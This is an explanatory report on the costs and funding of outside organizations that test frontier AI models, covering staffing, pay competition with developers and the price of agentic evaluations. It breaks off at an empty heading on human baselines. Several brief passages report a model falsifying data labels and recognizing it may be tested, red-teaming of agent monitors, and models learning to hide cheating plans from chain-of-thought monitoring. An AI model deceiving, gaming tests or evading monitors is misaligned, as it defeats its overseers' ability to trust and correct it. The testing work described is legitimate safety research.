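# Costs and Financial Fragility of Small Organizations That Test Frontier AI Models

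## Who the outside testers are, how they are paid and what they spend

A frontier developer is a company that builds the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. These companies test their own models for dangerous abilities and bad behavior, and they publish many of the results. An outside tester is a separate organization that examines a frontier developer's models or practices. It gives governments, customers and the public a second opinion from people whose employer does not sell the model. The organizations described below date from 2022 or later, and those that publish staff figures each have tens of researchers.

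Outside testing happens mostly by agreement with the developer. In *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (Kahn, 2026), Miles Brundage, who spent seven years at OpenAI, says that nobody forces developers to work with outside experts and that they more or less write their own rules. Testers can study a public product without permission, but they need the developer's consent to test an unreleased model or examine the inner workings of a released one.

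Much of the work consists of agentic evaluations, tests in which a model works through a many-step task using tools such as a command line. The nonprofit METR examined OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 (METR, 2026). It had access to the final model and to a "railfree" version, apparently one without the usual guardrails. OpenAI also let METR read the model's raw chain of thought (the reasoning it writes before answering), supplied a setup guide for the software through which the model acts, and answered a questionnaire. METR signed a standard non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the published account.

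Outside testers can have little time with a model. Apollo Research, a company that looks for signs of deception in AI models, had three days with a near-final version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and could see its chain of thought on only two of them. The model falsified data labels in 0.17% of runs, compared with 36% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but in 41–51% of samples it wrote that it might be in a test. Apollo's *A Science of Scheming* concludes that the low rates are not substantial evidence about the model's alignment either way, given this awareness and the short testing period.

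Some jobs are much larger. For its first Frontier Risk Report, METR had access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and to unpublished information about how the companies used them (METR, *Progress Report*, 2026). One METR researcher spent weeks working inside Anthropic, trying to disable or fool the software that monitors its AI agents.

### The organizations

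METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a US nonprofit that studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their AI agents. Its website lists at least 25 technical staff and seven operations staff, in addition to its leadership and policy staff. Donations pay for nearly all of its work. The donors it names include several foundations, individuals from the trading firm Jane Street, Britain's AI Security Institute, and The Audacious Project, a funding initiative housed at TED. A small part of its income comes from a contract to give the European AI Office technical help.

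Apollo Research is the only for-profit company in this group. Since January 2026 it has been a public benefit corporation (PBC), a US for-profit whose directors must weigh profit alongside a public purpose named in its charter. Between August 2024 and October 2026, Apollo listed 18 contributions to developers' published model reports, 13 of them for OpenAI, three for Anthropic and one each for Google DeepMind and Meta. In one of the 18, on Claude Opus 4.6, it declined to give a formal assessment. According to Apollo Research's *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026), its top research priority is now basic research on how deceptive behavior arises, with evaluations second, and another team builds Watcher, a product that monitors coding agents for the companies that use them.

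FAR.AI, a nonprofit founded in 2022, researches the robustness of AI systems and consults for organizations that build frontier models. Its announcement, *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026), describes a plan to grow from 15 researchers to more than 30 within a year. The $30 million is the total of the commitments it secured during 2025, not a yearly testing budget, and it also pays for workshops, fellowships and a policy team. In 2024 FAR.AI passed on $1.46 million in research grants to others, according to tax data that the website Siviq republishes, so its total spending also overstates what it spends on its own research.

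Epoch AI is a nonprofit best known for its data on AI trends and its benchmarks (standard sets of test problems), but it also does evaluation work for developers. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists paid or contractual work building and later auditing the FrontierMath mathematics benchmark for OpenAI, and evaluating models for Google DeepMind and xAI. Grants bring in far more money than this work. The largest, $22,732,096 for general support, came in October 2026 from Coefficient Giving, the philanthropic funder formerly called Open Philanthropy.

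Palisade Research, formed in 2023, is much smaller. It studies the offensive capabilities of AI systems, including deception and hacking, and spent about $1.5 million in 2024.

The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) is often mentioned alongside the testers but is not one itself. It is a nonprofit think tank that Brundage launched in January 2026 to work out what an audit of a frontier developer should consist of and how to get developers to accept one. AVERI is a founding member of the AI Evaluator Forum, and its staff helped write the forum's first standard. In *The Launch of AVERI*, Brundage says that it is "not trying to be the auditors exactly", but that it plans some pilot audits to show that such audits can work.

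### Where the money comes from

Gifts and grants are the main income of every nonprofit above. Some are unrestricted. METR, for instance, can spend the donations it collects through the platform every.org on salaries, computing or rent as it sees fit. Others must be spent on a specific purpose, such as two of Epoch AI's grants, $2.74 million for a tracker of data centers and $600,000 for computing. A restricted grant helps a tester less than its size suggests if the tester needs money for something else, because money for a data center tracker cannot pay for an urgent test.

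Testers disagree about which donors are acceptable. Elizabeth Barnes, METR's founder, once wrote that METR was open to gifts from individual employees of AI developers, as long as senior decision-makers were not involved and the gifts made up less than half of its funding. METR's *Why donate?* now rules out any donation made by frontier developers' employees or at their direction. AVERI accepts money from developers' current and former employees below executive rank. FAR.AI counts the AI Safety Fund among its principal supporters. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that frontier developers set up, backs that fund, so developers' money can reach a tester through a fund that chooses the recipients.

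Apollo Research generally asks the parties it works for to pay a fair market price. Its *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) also rules out payments that depend on the result, and grants or investments from organizations it tests or expects to test. FAR.AI explains in *We are committed to transparency* that it charges because working for free would subsidize private companies. It offers discounts to nonprofit and public bodies. Epoch AI charges for the same reason and aims to charge at least as much as industry consultants do.

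The argument is a good one, since AI companies are among the richest customers in the world and a charity's donors presumably did not mean their gifts for them. METR, however, takes no payment from AI companies, on the ground that independent funding helps keep its findings accurate. Both policies aim at independence, whether by not spending charitable money on a developer's behalf or by not needing the developer's future business.

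Only for-profit testers can raise money by selling shares to investors. Apollo raised a seed round, the first sale of shares in a young company, led by the venture firm 50Y. Apollo Research (2026) links this money to its product and expects philanthropy to keep covering its governance work and some research. Unlike donors, investors own part of the company and can expect a return, which must eventually come from customers. Apollo already has some customers. Its paper *Reducing the risk of misaligned AI* describes Watcher as in use at multinational enterprises and younger software companies. Nonprofits can still own shares in other companies. Epoch AI keeps part of its reserves in semiconductor and AI stocks, within a diversified portfolio, so a fall in those stocks would shrink its savings.

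Testers receive in-kind support, meaning goods or services instead of money, mainly as access to models and free tokens. A token is a unit of text, often a short word or part of a longer one, and developers charge for their models by the number of tokens read and written. An agentic evaluation uses many tokens because the model rereads much of its own record at each step and the tester repeats each task several times. Barnes described two forms of this help, free access for a particular evaluation and continuing free access for research when no evaluation is under way. METR calls its free tokens "significant" and uses them for engineering as well as for tests. Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Thinking Machines Lab have all offered AVERI similar credits. Kahn notes that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls on developers of models that could pose systemic risks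 to give external evaluators free access.

### Fixed, variable and in-kind costs

A tester's fixed costs stay about the same however many tests it runs. They include rent, insurance, security, the upkeep of testing software and, over a year or so, salaries. When a developer offers three days with a new model, the tester cannot hire a researcher for just those days. It needs someone who already knows the test environments, and it has to pay that person in the quiet weeks too. Variable costs, such as tokens, rented computers and payments to outside specialists, rise with each test.

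The split between fixed and variable costs matters because a tester only partly controls how many tests it runs. If it has fixed costs of *F* dollars a year and runs *n* tests that each add *v* dollars, the average cost of a test is *F*/*n* + *v*. A hypothetical tester with fixed costs of $4 million and variable costs of $100,000 a test would average $500,000 a test if it ran ten in a year, and $1.1 million if it ran four. If a developer cancels a test priced at $500,000, the tester loses that fee but saves only $100,000, which leaves it $400,000 short for salaries it still has to pay.

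Testers also pay some costs in cash and cover others with in-kind donations. Salaries are nearly always paid in cash, but tokens may be bought or donated. This makes testers' expenses hard to compare, because two organizations can run the same evaluation, one with purchased tokens and one with donated ones, and report very different expenses. The value of a donated token is also unclear. The tester would have to pay the developer's list price if the donations stopped, but supplying the token may cost the developer a good deal less.

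### METR's accounts for 2024

Most larger US charities file a yearly return, Form 990, with the Internal Revenue Service (IRS). The news organization ProPublica republishes the main figures, and its page *Model Evaluation And Threat Research* covers METR's 2024 return. METR's revenue that year was $13,639,155, of which $13,603,035 (99.7%) came from contributions and the remaining $36,120 from investment income. It reported no program service revenue, the form's term for money that a charity earns by doing its work, which is consistent with METR's statement that it does not charge developers.

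METR's expenses were $8,234,524, which left a surplus of $5,404,631. Its net assets (what it owned minus what it owed) at the end of the year were the same amount, because METR became a separate legal entity in 2024 and started the year's books from zero. This reserve would have covered just under eight months of spending at that year's rate.

METR's first year is hard to generalize from. METR grew out of the Alignment Research Center, an older nonprofit. Impala's database page *MODEL EVALUATION AND THREAT RESEARCH INC* lists the center as one of three organizations that made grants to METR in 2024. The largest grant exceeded $4.5 million, but the page doesn't show who made it. If the center did, about a third of METR's revenue was a transfer from the organization it grew out of, and the surplus is a poor guide to what METR could raise in an ordinary year. METR's expenses may be unusual too.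 Six of the people named in the return were also paid a total of $457,601 by a related organization, so METR's own books probably understate what its team cost.

METR paid its executives $1,118,235 and spent $2,962,402 on other salaries and wages, for a total of $4,080,637, or 49.6% of expenses. ProPublica's summary does not break down the other half, about $4.15 million. GiveRadar's charity-rating page, *Model Evaluation and Threat Research*, classifies 84% of METR's expenses, about $6.9 million, as program spending. That category groups spending by purpose rather than by what the money bought, so it can include both researchers' salaries and cloud computing bills.

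Palisade's return for the same year is some help, because Siviq republishes it line by line.

| Palisade Research, 2024 expenses | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Wages, including the executive director's | $302,258 | 20.0% |
| Payroll taxes and benefits | $29,367 | 1.9% |
| Contract research and other contract work | $571,308 | 37.9% |
| Information technology | $163,291 | 10.8% |
| Conferences and travel | $207,808 | 13.8% |
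| Premises | $71,946 | 4.8% |
| Recruiting, legal fees, office costs and the rest | $162,853 | 10.8% |
| Total | $1,508,831 | 100% |

About three-fifths of Palisade's expenses went to paying people, but only a fifth went to wages, because it bought most of its research labor on contract.

METR's 49.6% is also a minimum for what it spent on people, because it excludes payroll taxes, benefits and contractors. At Palisade's rate, the payroll taxes would have been around $315,000, less than a tenth of the gap. METR certainly used contractors, since in 2026 it moved some of its strongest infrastructure contractors into full-time jobs. The skilled people it pays to attempt its tasks, so that it can compare models with humans, are probably contractors too. Cloud computing, premises and travel must account for some of the remainder, but how much went to each is a guess. Palisade's percentages can't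 be applied to METR, because Palisade is a fifth of METR's size and had a conference to pay for that year.

These figures may leave out donated tokens. Under the IRS's instructions for Form 990, a charity does not count donated services, or the free use of equipment or facilities, as contributions. The form has a line for noncash gifts, where Palisade entered $15,900, but that line is for property. Free access to a model that runs on the developer's own computers looks much more like a service. If METR treated it as one, a million dollars' worth of donated tokens would have added nothing to its revenue or expenses. In that case, the $8.2 million is what METR paid out in 2024, and the full cost of its work was higher by an amount that outsiders cannot work out from the return.

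AVERI's launch budget provides a rough check on the cost of employing one person. Kahn reports that AVERI wanted $13 million to cover 14 staff and two years of operations, and had raised $7.5 million of it at launch. The full budget works out to about $464,000 per staff member per year, which has to cover benefits, premises, travel, tools and pilot projects as well as pay. It probably includes little computing, since AVERI does not test models routinely and has offers of free credits for when it needs them. The figure is therefore closer to the cost of keeping one person at work in this field before any large token bills. At that rate, the $7.5 million would have supported the full team for about 14 months.

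At AVERI's rate per staff-year, METR's 2024 spending would have paid for about 18 staff-years. METR has grown a good deal since, adding researchers, an experienced chief operating officer and policy staff in the first half of 2026 alone, but the available accounts don't cover that growth. In May 2026, GiveRadar still listed only METR's 2024 return, and the figures that Impala labels "2025" are the 2024 figures. The 32 technical and operations staff on METR's website would cost about $15 million a year at AVERI's rate, about 80% more than METR spent in 2024. That estimate excludes METR's leadership, its policy staff and any large purchase of computing.

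## Technical salaries and the pay offered by frontier developers

Staff are a tester's largest cost, and many of the people it wants to hire could work for a frontier developer instead. Testers and developers compete for the same people because a tester has to judge a developer's reasons for calling a model safe, and those reasons depend on how the developer trained it. For example, a developer might search a model's chain of thought for plans to cheat and find almost none. That is reassuring if the developer did not reward or penalize the chain of thought during training. If it penalized the model for writing such plans down, the model may only have learned to leave them out. Someone who has never trained a model may not think to ask whether the developer did this.

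METR gave much the same reason in an appeal for donations. It said developers' safety arguments were becoming more complex and depended on details of training and safeguards, so it had to employ people who might otherwise work for the developers. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) adds that many of the key details are confidential, often rightly, and take expert judgment to interpret. Readers of a tester's report cannot check those details themselves, so they have to trust that the testers understood them.

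Some of METR's job adverts ask for knowledge of frontier models. *Member of Technical Staff, Cyberforensics* describes a job investigating incidents inside a developer for up to several weeks at a time. Candidates need experience with serious security breaches. They also need to know how developers train and deploy frontier models, including the reinforcement learning (training by reward) that follows initial training, well enough to reason about what caused an incident. For an older job, the ideal candidate in METR's *ML Research Engineer/Scientist* had substantial experience with frontier language models. Few employers can provide that experience, and the largest of them are the developers.

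METR's other technical jobs draw on a much larger pool of candidates, though METR still has to outbid other technology companies for them. In its June 2026 job listings, METR (2026) wanted an infrastructure engineer with at least eight years' experience of cloud systems, but treated familiarity with AI safety as a bonus. METR's *Platform Engineer, Application Security* requires seven years' experience in security, software or a related field and lists AI security research as optional. METR's *Member of Technical Staff, Evaluation Execution* mainly requires strong software engineering.

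### What testers offer

METR publishes a pay range with most of its job adverts. The table lists these alongside one range each from Apollo Research and FAR.AI. METR advertised its general research job in March 2026 as *Member of Technical Staff, Research*. The Apollo range comes from COL Limited's autumn 2025 advert, *Evals Research Scientist / Engineer*.

| Employer and job | Date of advert | Advertised pay per year |
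|---|---|---|
| METR, machine learning research engineer or scientist | Undated, older | $158,000–$276,000 |
| METR, research engineer | Online in May 2024 | $180,000–$420,000 |
| METR, another technical job | Online in May 2024 | $209,000–$555,000 |
| METR, senior research engineer or scientist | November 2025 | $257,795–$450,885 |
| METR, research stream lead | December 2025 | $250,000–$450,000 |
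| METR, technical staff, research | March 2026 | $250,000–$450,000 |
| METR, technical staff, research | June 2026 | $285,548–$503,116 |
| METR, cloud infrastructure engineer | June 2026 | $285,548–$428,581 |
| METR, evaluation execution | August 2026 | $286,000–$503,000 |
| METR, application security | 2026 | $328,000–$579,000 |
| METR, cyberforensics | August 2026 | $402,048–$578,583 |
| COL Limited, for Apollo Research in London | Autumn 2025 | £100,000–£200,000 |
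| FAR.AI, senior research engineer | Undated | $150,000–$250,000 |

Comparing these maximums can suggest a false trend in METR's top pay, because they are for different jobs and several of the ranges cover everyone from fairly junior staff to very senior ones. The maximum from March 2026 ($450,000) is 19% lower than the one from May 2024 ($555,000), but the maximum from June 2026 is 82% higher than the $276,000 in the undated research advert.

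One comparison does hold the job constant. METR advertised an opening at $250,000 to $450,000 in March. *Member of Technical Staff* (2026), the listing for that opening, which was posted on March 10, showed the higher range by June 12. In about three months, METR raised the bottom of the range by 14% and the top by 12%. It also said that it might pay "much higher" sums to very experienced and exceptional researchers, so $503,116 is not a firm ceiling.

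Other testers offer much less. At $1.33 to the pound, Apollo's range is $133,000 to $266,000, so its maximum is below the $285,548 minimum that METR advertised for researchers in June 2026. Lower salaries in London may account for much of that difference, but they can't explain FAR.AI's range, because FAR.AI has offices in Berkeley, where METR is based. FAR.AI's advert is undated, though, and may predate the recent rises.

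If the 25 technical staff listed on METR's website all earned about $394,000, the middle of its advertised range for research roles, their salaries would total $9.9 million a year, more than METR spent in all of 2024. Existing staff may earn less than the advertised rates, but the estimate excludes payroll taxes, benefits and non-technical staff.

### Salary and shares at the developers

METR does not fall behind on base pay. Simplify's *What Is a Member of Technical Staff (MTS)?*, a 2026 guide from a job-search company, puts base salaries at Anthropic at roughly $300,000 to $425,000, depending on seniority. METR's range for research jobs starts slightly lower and ends much higher. These figures support METR's claim on its *Careers* page that its base salaries are "competitive with top AI labs", at least for ordinary technical jobs.

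The gap is in equity, meaning shares in the employer or rights to buy them. Citing the pay-comparison site Levels.fyi, Simplify reports median total pay of about $545,000 a year at Anthropic, with individual reports from $198,000 to $759,000. It warns that such public figures are sometimes inconsistent and give only a rough idea. Taken at face value, they imply that shares and any bonuses add between $120,000 and $245,000 a year to a typical salary. METR is a charity and has no shares to give. Its president, Chris Painter, told Business Insider in August 2026 that METR's pay was close to the developers' but came without stock, according to 金融界's *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026), a Chinese account of the interview.

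Two hypothetical offers show how much that omission can matter. A tester and a developer each offer a researcher a salary of $400,000. The developer adds shares worth $1.2 million, a quarter of which vest, or become the researcher's own, after each year in the job. If the share price doesn't change, the developer's offer is worth $700,000 a year. It is worth $1 million a year if the price doubles before any shares vest, $550,000 if the price halves, and the same as the tester's offer only if the shares become worthless.

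To match the developer's offer in cash, with the shares valued at their original price, the tester would have to pay 75% more. For a team of 25, the extra cost would be $7.5 million a year, nearly as much as METR spent in total in 2024. Using Simplify's figures, which imply a smaller gap, the extra cost would be about $3 million to $6 million. METR's benefits make up little of the difference. It matches employees' retirement contributions up to 8% of salary, or at most $32,000 on a $400,000 salary, and legal limits on those contributions reduce the actual amount.

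Shares are riskier than salary, so a cautious person will value them below their market price, by an amount that depends on the company. In June 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to go public, The Next Web (2026) argued that a grant of shares before such a sale could be worth more than a comfortable salary at a very large company whose stock was already expensive. Anthropic went public in November 2026, so new recruits there have missed that gain, but holders of its shares now have a market price for them and can eventually sell them publicly.

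Apollo, unlike METR, is a company and can give its staff equity. COL Limited's summary of benefits for the Apollo job does not include equity, but other Apollo adverts with the same salary range do. Equity in a young testing company is probably riskier than equity in Anthropic. Fortune (2026) reported in January that even newer AI developers with huge investments, such as Thinking Machines, were struggling to keep staff, partly because they could not give many people the high six-figure and seven-figure cash packages that larger rivals reportedly paid, and partly because recruits might see their stock options as riskier.

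No tester can match the highest pay that frontier developers offer. Fortune (2025) reported that some leading OpenAI researchers could earn more than $10 million a year, so one of them might cost more than all of METR did in 2024. To keep staff from leaving for a start-up founded by one of its co-founders, OpenAI had reportedly offered retention bonuses of more than $2 million and additional equity of $20 million or more. Google DeepMind was reportedly paying some researchers their normal salaries for six to twelve months after they left, provided they did not join a rival in that time. These 2025 figures show how much a developer can spend to keep someone, but they cover only a small number of top researchers, and a tester can do most of its work without such people.

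### Moves between testers and developers

Vesting also makes leaving a developer more expensive than the difference in yearly pay. Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who resigned in 2026 over the safety of AI, told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had left two months before his equity would have vested. Someone who moves to a tester at that point gives up shares they have nearly earned, as well as future grants. Coxon would have secured his first shares by waiting two months, but more shares usually vest later, so employees nearly always have a reason to stay a little longer.

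Coxon also said that he no longer stood to gain from a higher valuation of Anthropic. A researcher who leaves a developer after vesting may still own its shares. A tester that hires such a shareholder gains needed experience but also employs someone with a financial interest in a company it tests. It could ask recruits to sell their shares or keep them off work on that company, but a team of a few dozen people would find it hard to work around such conflicts.

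Researchers are known to have moved in both directions between frontier developers and outside organizations. Elizabeth Barnes left OpenAI in 2022 and founded METR, and Miles Brundage went from OpenAI to founding AVERI. Anthropic has hired a number of safety researchers from outside the industry. Barnes has listed, from memory, 30 people at Anthropic who had previously worked on technical AI safety elsewhere, and she expected to be wrong about two or so. Of these, 21 had been at OpenAI or Google DeepMind, and nine had worked full-time on safety at universities or nonprofits. By this count, Anthropic hired most of its experienced safety staff from other developers, though nine people are still a lot for a small field to lose.

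The list doesn't separate testing organizations from other nonprofits, so it can't be used to measure how often testers lose staff to developers. But even a low rate could hurt them. METR expects to send a cyberforensics researcher to work inside a developer as part of a team of two to five. If one person resigned, the team would lose between a fifth and a half of its members, along with what that person had learned about the developer's systems.

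### Would more money end the shortage?

METR has changed its account of what limits its growth. In an appeal for donations, it called the growth of its team the central constraint on its work and said that fundraising held back recruitment "to some degree", especially given the "skyrocketing" pay at AI companies. The appeal is undated but probably dates from 2025, since a reply to it dates METR's grant from The Audacious Project to the previous year. In August 2026, Barnes told Business Insider that METR could raise the money it needed but was held back by the supply of talented people. According to 金融界, METR had 35 staff at the time and would ideally have been many times larger.

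This is a shift of emphasis more than a reversal, since the earlier post already put people first. The claim that money is not METR's main problem is fairly credible, because a charity has little to gain from telling possible donors so. METR had also stopped accepting donations from developers' employees by then, which would be odd for an organization short of funds. But Barnes was speaking about METR, which is unusually well known and pays more than the other testers in the table. Money might still limit an organization that pays half as much.

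Several US lawmakers want independent organizations to audit frontier developers, but *Independent AI auditors have a recruitment problem* (Irwin, 2026) reports that too few people have the skills to staff a demanding version of such a system. Kevin Frazier, who teaches at the University of Texas School of Law, told Irwin that "the AI universe is a very small one" and that very few people can answer the technical questions or the related ones about corporate governance. Nat Purser of AVERI called continuous auditing "a really intensive ask" but did not expect the difficulty to be insurmountable.

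New laws could make the shortage worse before they relieve it. In July 2026, Illinois passed a fairly light auditing requirement that holds companies to their own promises. A bill before the Massachusetts legislature in November would go much further, requiring annual compliance audits and independent evaluations of catastrophic risk roughly every four months. In an advert for evaluation staff, METR wrote that its staff had just spent three months on an industry-wide risk assessment, and acknowledged that it could not yet run evaluations with the scale, speed and reliability that a formal role in regulation would need. If each round of evaluations took three months, the Massachusetts schedule would occupy the people involved for about nine months of every year.

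Higher pay would plausibly ease the shortage, since a tester that cannot fill a job at $500,000 might fill it at $800,000. The case is strongest for cloud and security jobs, because many people outside AI safety can do them and the main obstacle is that other companies also pay well. Some candidates for research jobs are presumably also close to undecided between a tester and a developer, and an extra $100,000 would sway a few of them.

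Money can also pay for training. METR has hired people without long experience in the field, including one straight from an undergraduate degree and another partway through a doctorate in theoretical computer science. Fellowships and paid trial periods could bring in more people like them. A testing organization with more money could also hire people before it needs them and give them a year to learn, instead of looking only for those who can start work on an unreleased model immediately.

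Higher pay does not immediately increase the number of qualified people. If 100 people can do a certain kind of evaluation, and testers, governments and developers together want 150, a tester that raises its pay can fill its vacancies only by leaving another employer with more. Hiring from a developer increases the total amount of outside testing. But when a tester hires from another tester or a government institute, the same people do similar work for higher pay, and the donors who support several of these groups cover the increase.

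How much testing organizations draw on each other's pool of staff is disputed. Barnes has said that METR tracks this because she does not want to pull people away from other good work, and that only two or three of its employees were in full-time technical safety jobs before they joined. A critic in the same discussion recognized about half of METR's staff as people who had been around AI safety for four to eight years and would probably have found related work elsewhere. Barnes agreed that she had first overstated her claim but did not accept the critic's conclusion. She was counting people already employed as technical safety researchers, while the critic was counting anyone committed to the cause. The critic's count is the better guide to whether METR's hiring leaves other safety groups short of staff, though Barnes's count shows that METR does train people.

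Training new evaluators also takes time, which Irwin reports may be longer than many people realize, and it takes up the time of experienced evaluators, who are already scarce. METR researcher Neev Parikh told Business Insider that the shortage already limited the number of questions METR could study, particularly about the internal reasoning of models, and that he would be very happy to see the whole field grow tenfold. Higher pay could not produce that growth within a year. Even if testers raised salaries, developers would still have other attractions. The Next Web describes access to computing power as half of the reason researchers move between AI companies, and testers have far less of it to offer than developers do.

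Higher pay therefore looks like a good remedy for the shortage of engineers and a partial one for the shortage of people who understand how developers train frontier models. For the second group, training new people is likely to add more to the field over a few years than spending the money on outbidding other testers, and it would be cheaper. The $7.5 million a year needed to match the developer's offer in the example above could instead pay 30 trainees $250,000 each, though someone would still need to find time to teach them.

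Some people see a bigger obstacle than pay or training. An opinion article in Fortune (2026) argues that the field lacks a system that requires and rewards independent evaluation, and that voluntary disclosure of failures by companies is no substitute. Painter told Business Insider that if clear rules existed, more employees of AI companies might be willing to join METR even without stock, and the field could grow very quickly. Nobody has tried this yet at any scale. A law would create demand for evaluators as soon as it took effect, but the people it attracted would arrive over months and years. Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer are working on a federal bill that allows for this delay. Jacobs told Irwin that the government would do some of the auditing itself until enough independent organizations could take over.

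## Computing and human baselines for agentic evaluations

Besides payroll, a tester running an agentic evaluation must pay for computing, mainly tokens, and for human baselines, which are timed or scored attempts by skilled people at the same tasks. Without these baselines, a tester could report that a model solved 60% of its tasks but would have little idea how hard those tasks were.

### What one evaluation costs

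Suppose an evaluation has *T* tasks, and the agent (the model plus the software that gives it tools) attempts each task *R* times. In each attempt, or run, it reads *I* tokens and writes *O* tokens. Developers charge one price for a token read, *p*, and a higher one for a token written, *q*. The agent also needs a computer to work on, which costs *M* per run. The computing bill is then:

*T* × *R* × (*I* × *p* + *O* × *q* + *M*)

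*M* is small for a task that needs only a command line, but much larger if the agent has to train a model. RE-Bench, METR's set of seven research engineering problems, allows eight hours per problem on one to six Nvidia H100 chips. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) uses a price of $2.50 per chip-hour. At that rate, the machines cost $20 to $120 per run, excluding the cost of the agent's tokens.

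Long tasks cost disproportionately more than short ones because a language model keeps no memory between steps and agents often resend the earlier record, as McKinsey explains. If the instructions take up *s* tokens and each step adds *a* tokens, the model reads *s* tokens at the first step, *s* + *a* at the second and *s* + 2*a* at the third. Over *k* steps it reads *ks* + *ak*(*k* − 1)/2 tokens. The second term grows with the square of *k*, so doubling the number of steps in a long task nearly quadruples the number of tokens read.

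Developers reduce the cost of rereading through caching. They store the processed form of text that the model has just read, and charge less for it when the next request starts with the same text. However, the amount of text reread still grows with the square of the number of steps.

This worked example uses the September 2025 list prices for Claude Opus 4.1 recorded in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025), which were $15 per million input tokens and $75 per million output tokens. Token costs are proportional to these prices, so readers can easily recalculate them for a newer model. The size of the evaluation follows METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, which describes six runs per task and about 1,000 runs in all, or roughly 170 tasks.

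The other numbers are assumptions. The instructions take up 5,000 tokens, and the agent needs 50 steps. Each step adds 1,000 tokens, of which the model writes 300 and the computer returns the rest. Cached text costs a tenth of the normal price, and the computer costs $1 for every 50 steps.

In one run, the model reads 1,475,000 tokens, of which 54,000 are new and the rest are reread. The new tokens cost $0.81, the reread tokens $2.13, and the tokens the model writes $1.13. Including the machine, the run costs $5.07, and all 1,020 runs cost about $5,200. In March 2026, METR (2026) described a suite of about 230 tasks, typically with eight attempts at each. On the same assumptions, running that suite would cost about $9,300.

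| Version of the example | Total cost | Multiple of base case |
|---|---|---|
| Base case: 6 runs per task, 50 steps | $5,200 | 1 |
| 12 runs per task | $10,300 | 2.0 |
| 100 steps | $14,100 | 2.7 |
| 100-step tasks with the token budget cut in half | $8,100 | 1.6 |
| 200 steps | $43,500 | 8.4 |
| 50 steps without caching | $24,700 | 4.8 |
| 50 steps at the prices of Gemini 2.0 Flash | $1,000 | 0.2 |

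The model's price has the largest effect on the bill. Gemini 2.0 Flash cost $0.10 per million tokens read and $0.40 per million written, so its tokens would cost $26 for the whole evaluation, and nearly all the rest of the bill would be for machines. But testers have little control over the model's price, because they can't swap the model they want to test for a cheaper one.

Task length affects cost more than anything else a tester controls. Running four times as many tasks costs four times as much, but running tasks with four times as many steps costs more than eight times as much, even with caching. Changing the token budget, a cap on the tokens an agent may use in one run, has a less than proportional effect on the number of steps because the last steps use the most tokens. Halving the budget of a 100-step run stops the agent after 69 steps, and doubling it would let the agent continue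 only to step 143.

Real bills will be higher than the formula's estimate. METR first tries out each model on a separate set of tasks to find software that suits the model. It then often has to restart runs because the infrastructure breaks or a task needs fixing. The 1,000 runs should take about a day, but METR says the whole process typically takes at least one to two weeks.

### Why testers repeat each task

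Running each task once instead of six times would cut the example's cost by five-sixths, but the same agent can solve a task once and fail it the next time. If the agent has a 50% chance of success, a single run will give an estimate of either 0% or 100%. Six runs give an estimate with a standard error (the typical size of the error due to chance) of about 20 percentage points, and halving that error takes 24 runs.

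Repeated runs add much less precision to the average over a whole suite. On METR's tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, a GPT-5 agent succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. If all 170 tasks in the example followed this pattern, with a 50% success rate on the mixed third, going from one run per task to six would reduce the standard error of the average only from 3.8 percentage points to 3.3. Using the same 1,020 runs on 1,020 different tasks would reduce it to 1.6.

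A tester that only wants an average score should spend on more tasks before more runs. But somebody has to write and check each new task, and usually pay people to attempt it, which can cost far more than the tokens. Repeated runs are also the only way to learn how reliable an agent is on a given task. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* reports that performance on τ-bench, a customer service benchmark, can fall from 60% on a single run to 25% when the agent has to succeed in each of eight runs.

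### What published evaluations have cost

The Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL) is unusually open about its costs. Kapoor and colleagues tested nine models on nine benchmarks in coding, web navigation, science and customer service. Their 21,730 runs cost about $40,000, or about $1.84 each. That average covers both cheap and expensive models, and many of the tasks are short. The cost of a single pass, meaning one agent's attempt at every task in a benchmark, varies greatly. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* compiled the figures below in April 2026.

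| Benchmark | What the agent has to do | Cost of one pass |
|---|---|---|
| TAU-bench Airline | Handle airline customers' requests | $0.31–$180 |
| SWE-bench Verified Mini | Fix 50 software problems | $4–$1,600 |
| GAIA | Answer questions that need web searches and reasoning | $7.80–$2,829 |
| RE-Bench | Solve seven research engineering problems | $140–$840, for chips alone |
| MLE-bench | Enter 75 machine learning competitions | About $5,500 |
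| PaperBench | Replicate 20 research papers | About $9,500 |

The upper figure for SWE-bench Verified Mini works out to $32 per problem, so the worked example's $5 per run is not unusually high. PaperBench is expensive partly because a second model has to grade the work against thousands of criteria. Grading costs $66 per paper with a cheap model as the judge and would cost about $830 with a stronger one. OpenAI, which built the benchmark, also made a version that grades only the code, without running it, because many groups could not afford the full test.

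Two later papers give similar figures. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026), which draws on HAL's data, reports that running one agent on eight benchmarks costs a median of about $800 in fees to developers. *EarlyEval* (2026) uses a different public leaderboard, the OpenHands Index, and reports that one pass over a benchmark of software problems with images cost more than $2,200 for the most expensive of three frontier models. Such figures are only roughly comparable, since some exclude the savings from caching. *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks* (2026) recalculated the costs of HAL runs by a single method and found that inconsistent accounting can distort comparisons between agents.

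Most of these figures cover only one run per task. Running everything in HAL eight times would raise its cost from $40,000 to about $320,000. By April 2026, HAL had paused its evaluations of new models to work on reliability.

Epoch AI received $600,000 for computing in July 2026, which gives an idea of what one tester can spend. That sum would pay for 15 sweeps of HAL's size with one run per task, but fewer than two with eight runs per task. It would also cover about 116 evaluations like the base case above, or 14 with 200-step tasks. At AVERI's budgeted rate, it would pay one person for about 1.3 years. Computing is therefore a serious expense for a tester but probably much smaller than the payroll, especially when developers supply some of the tokens free.

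### Human baselines

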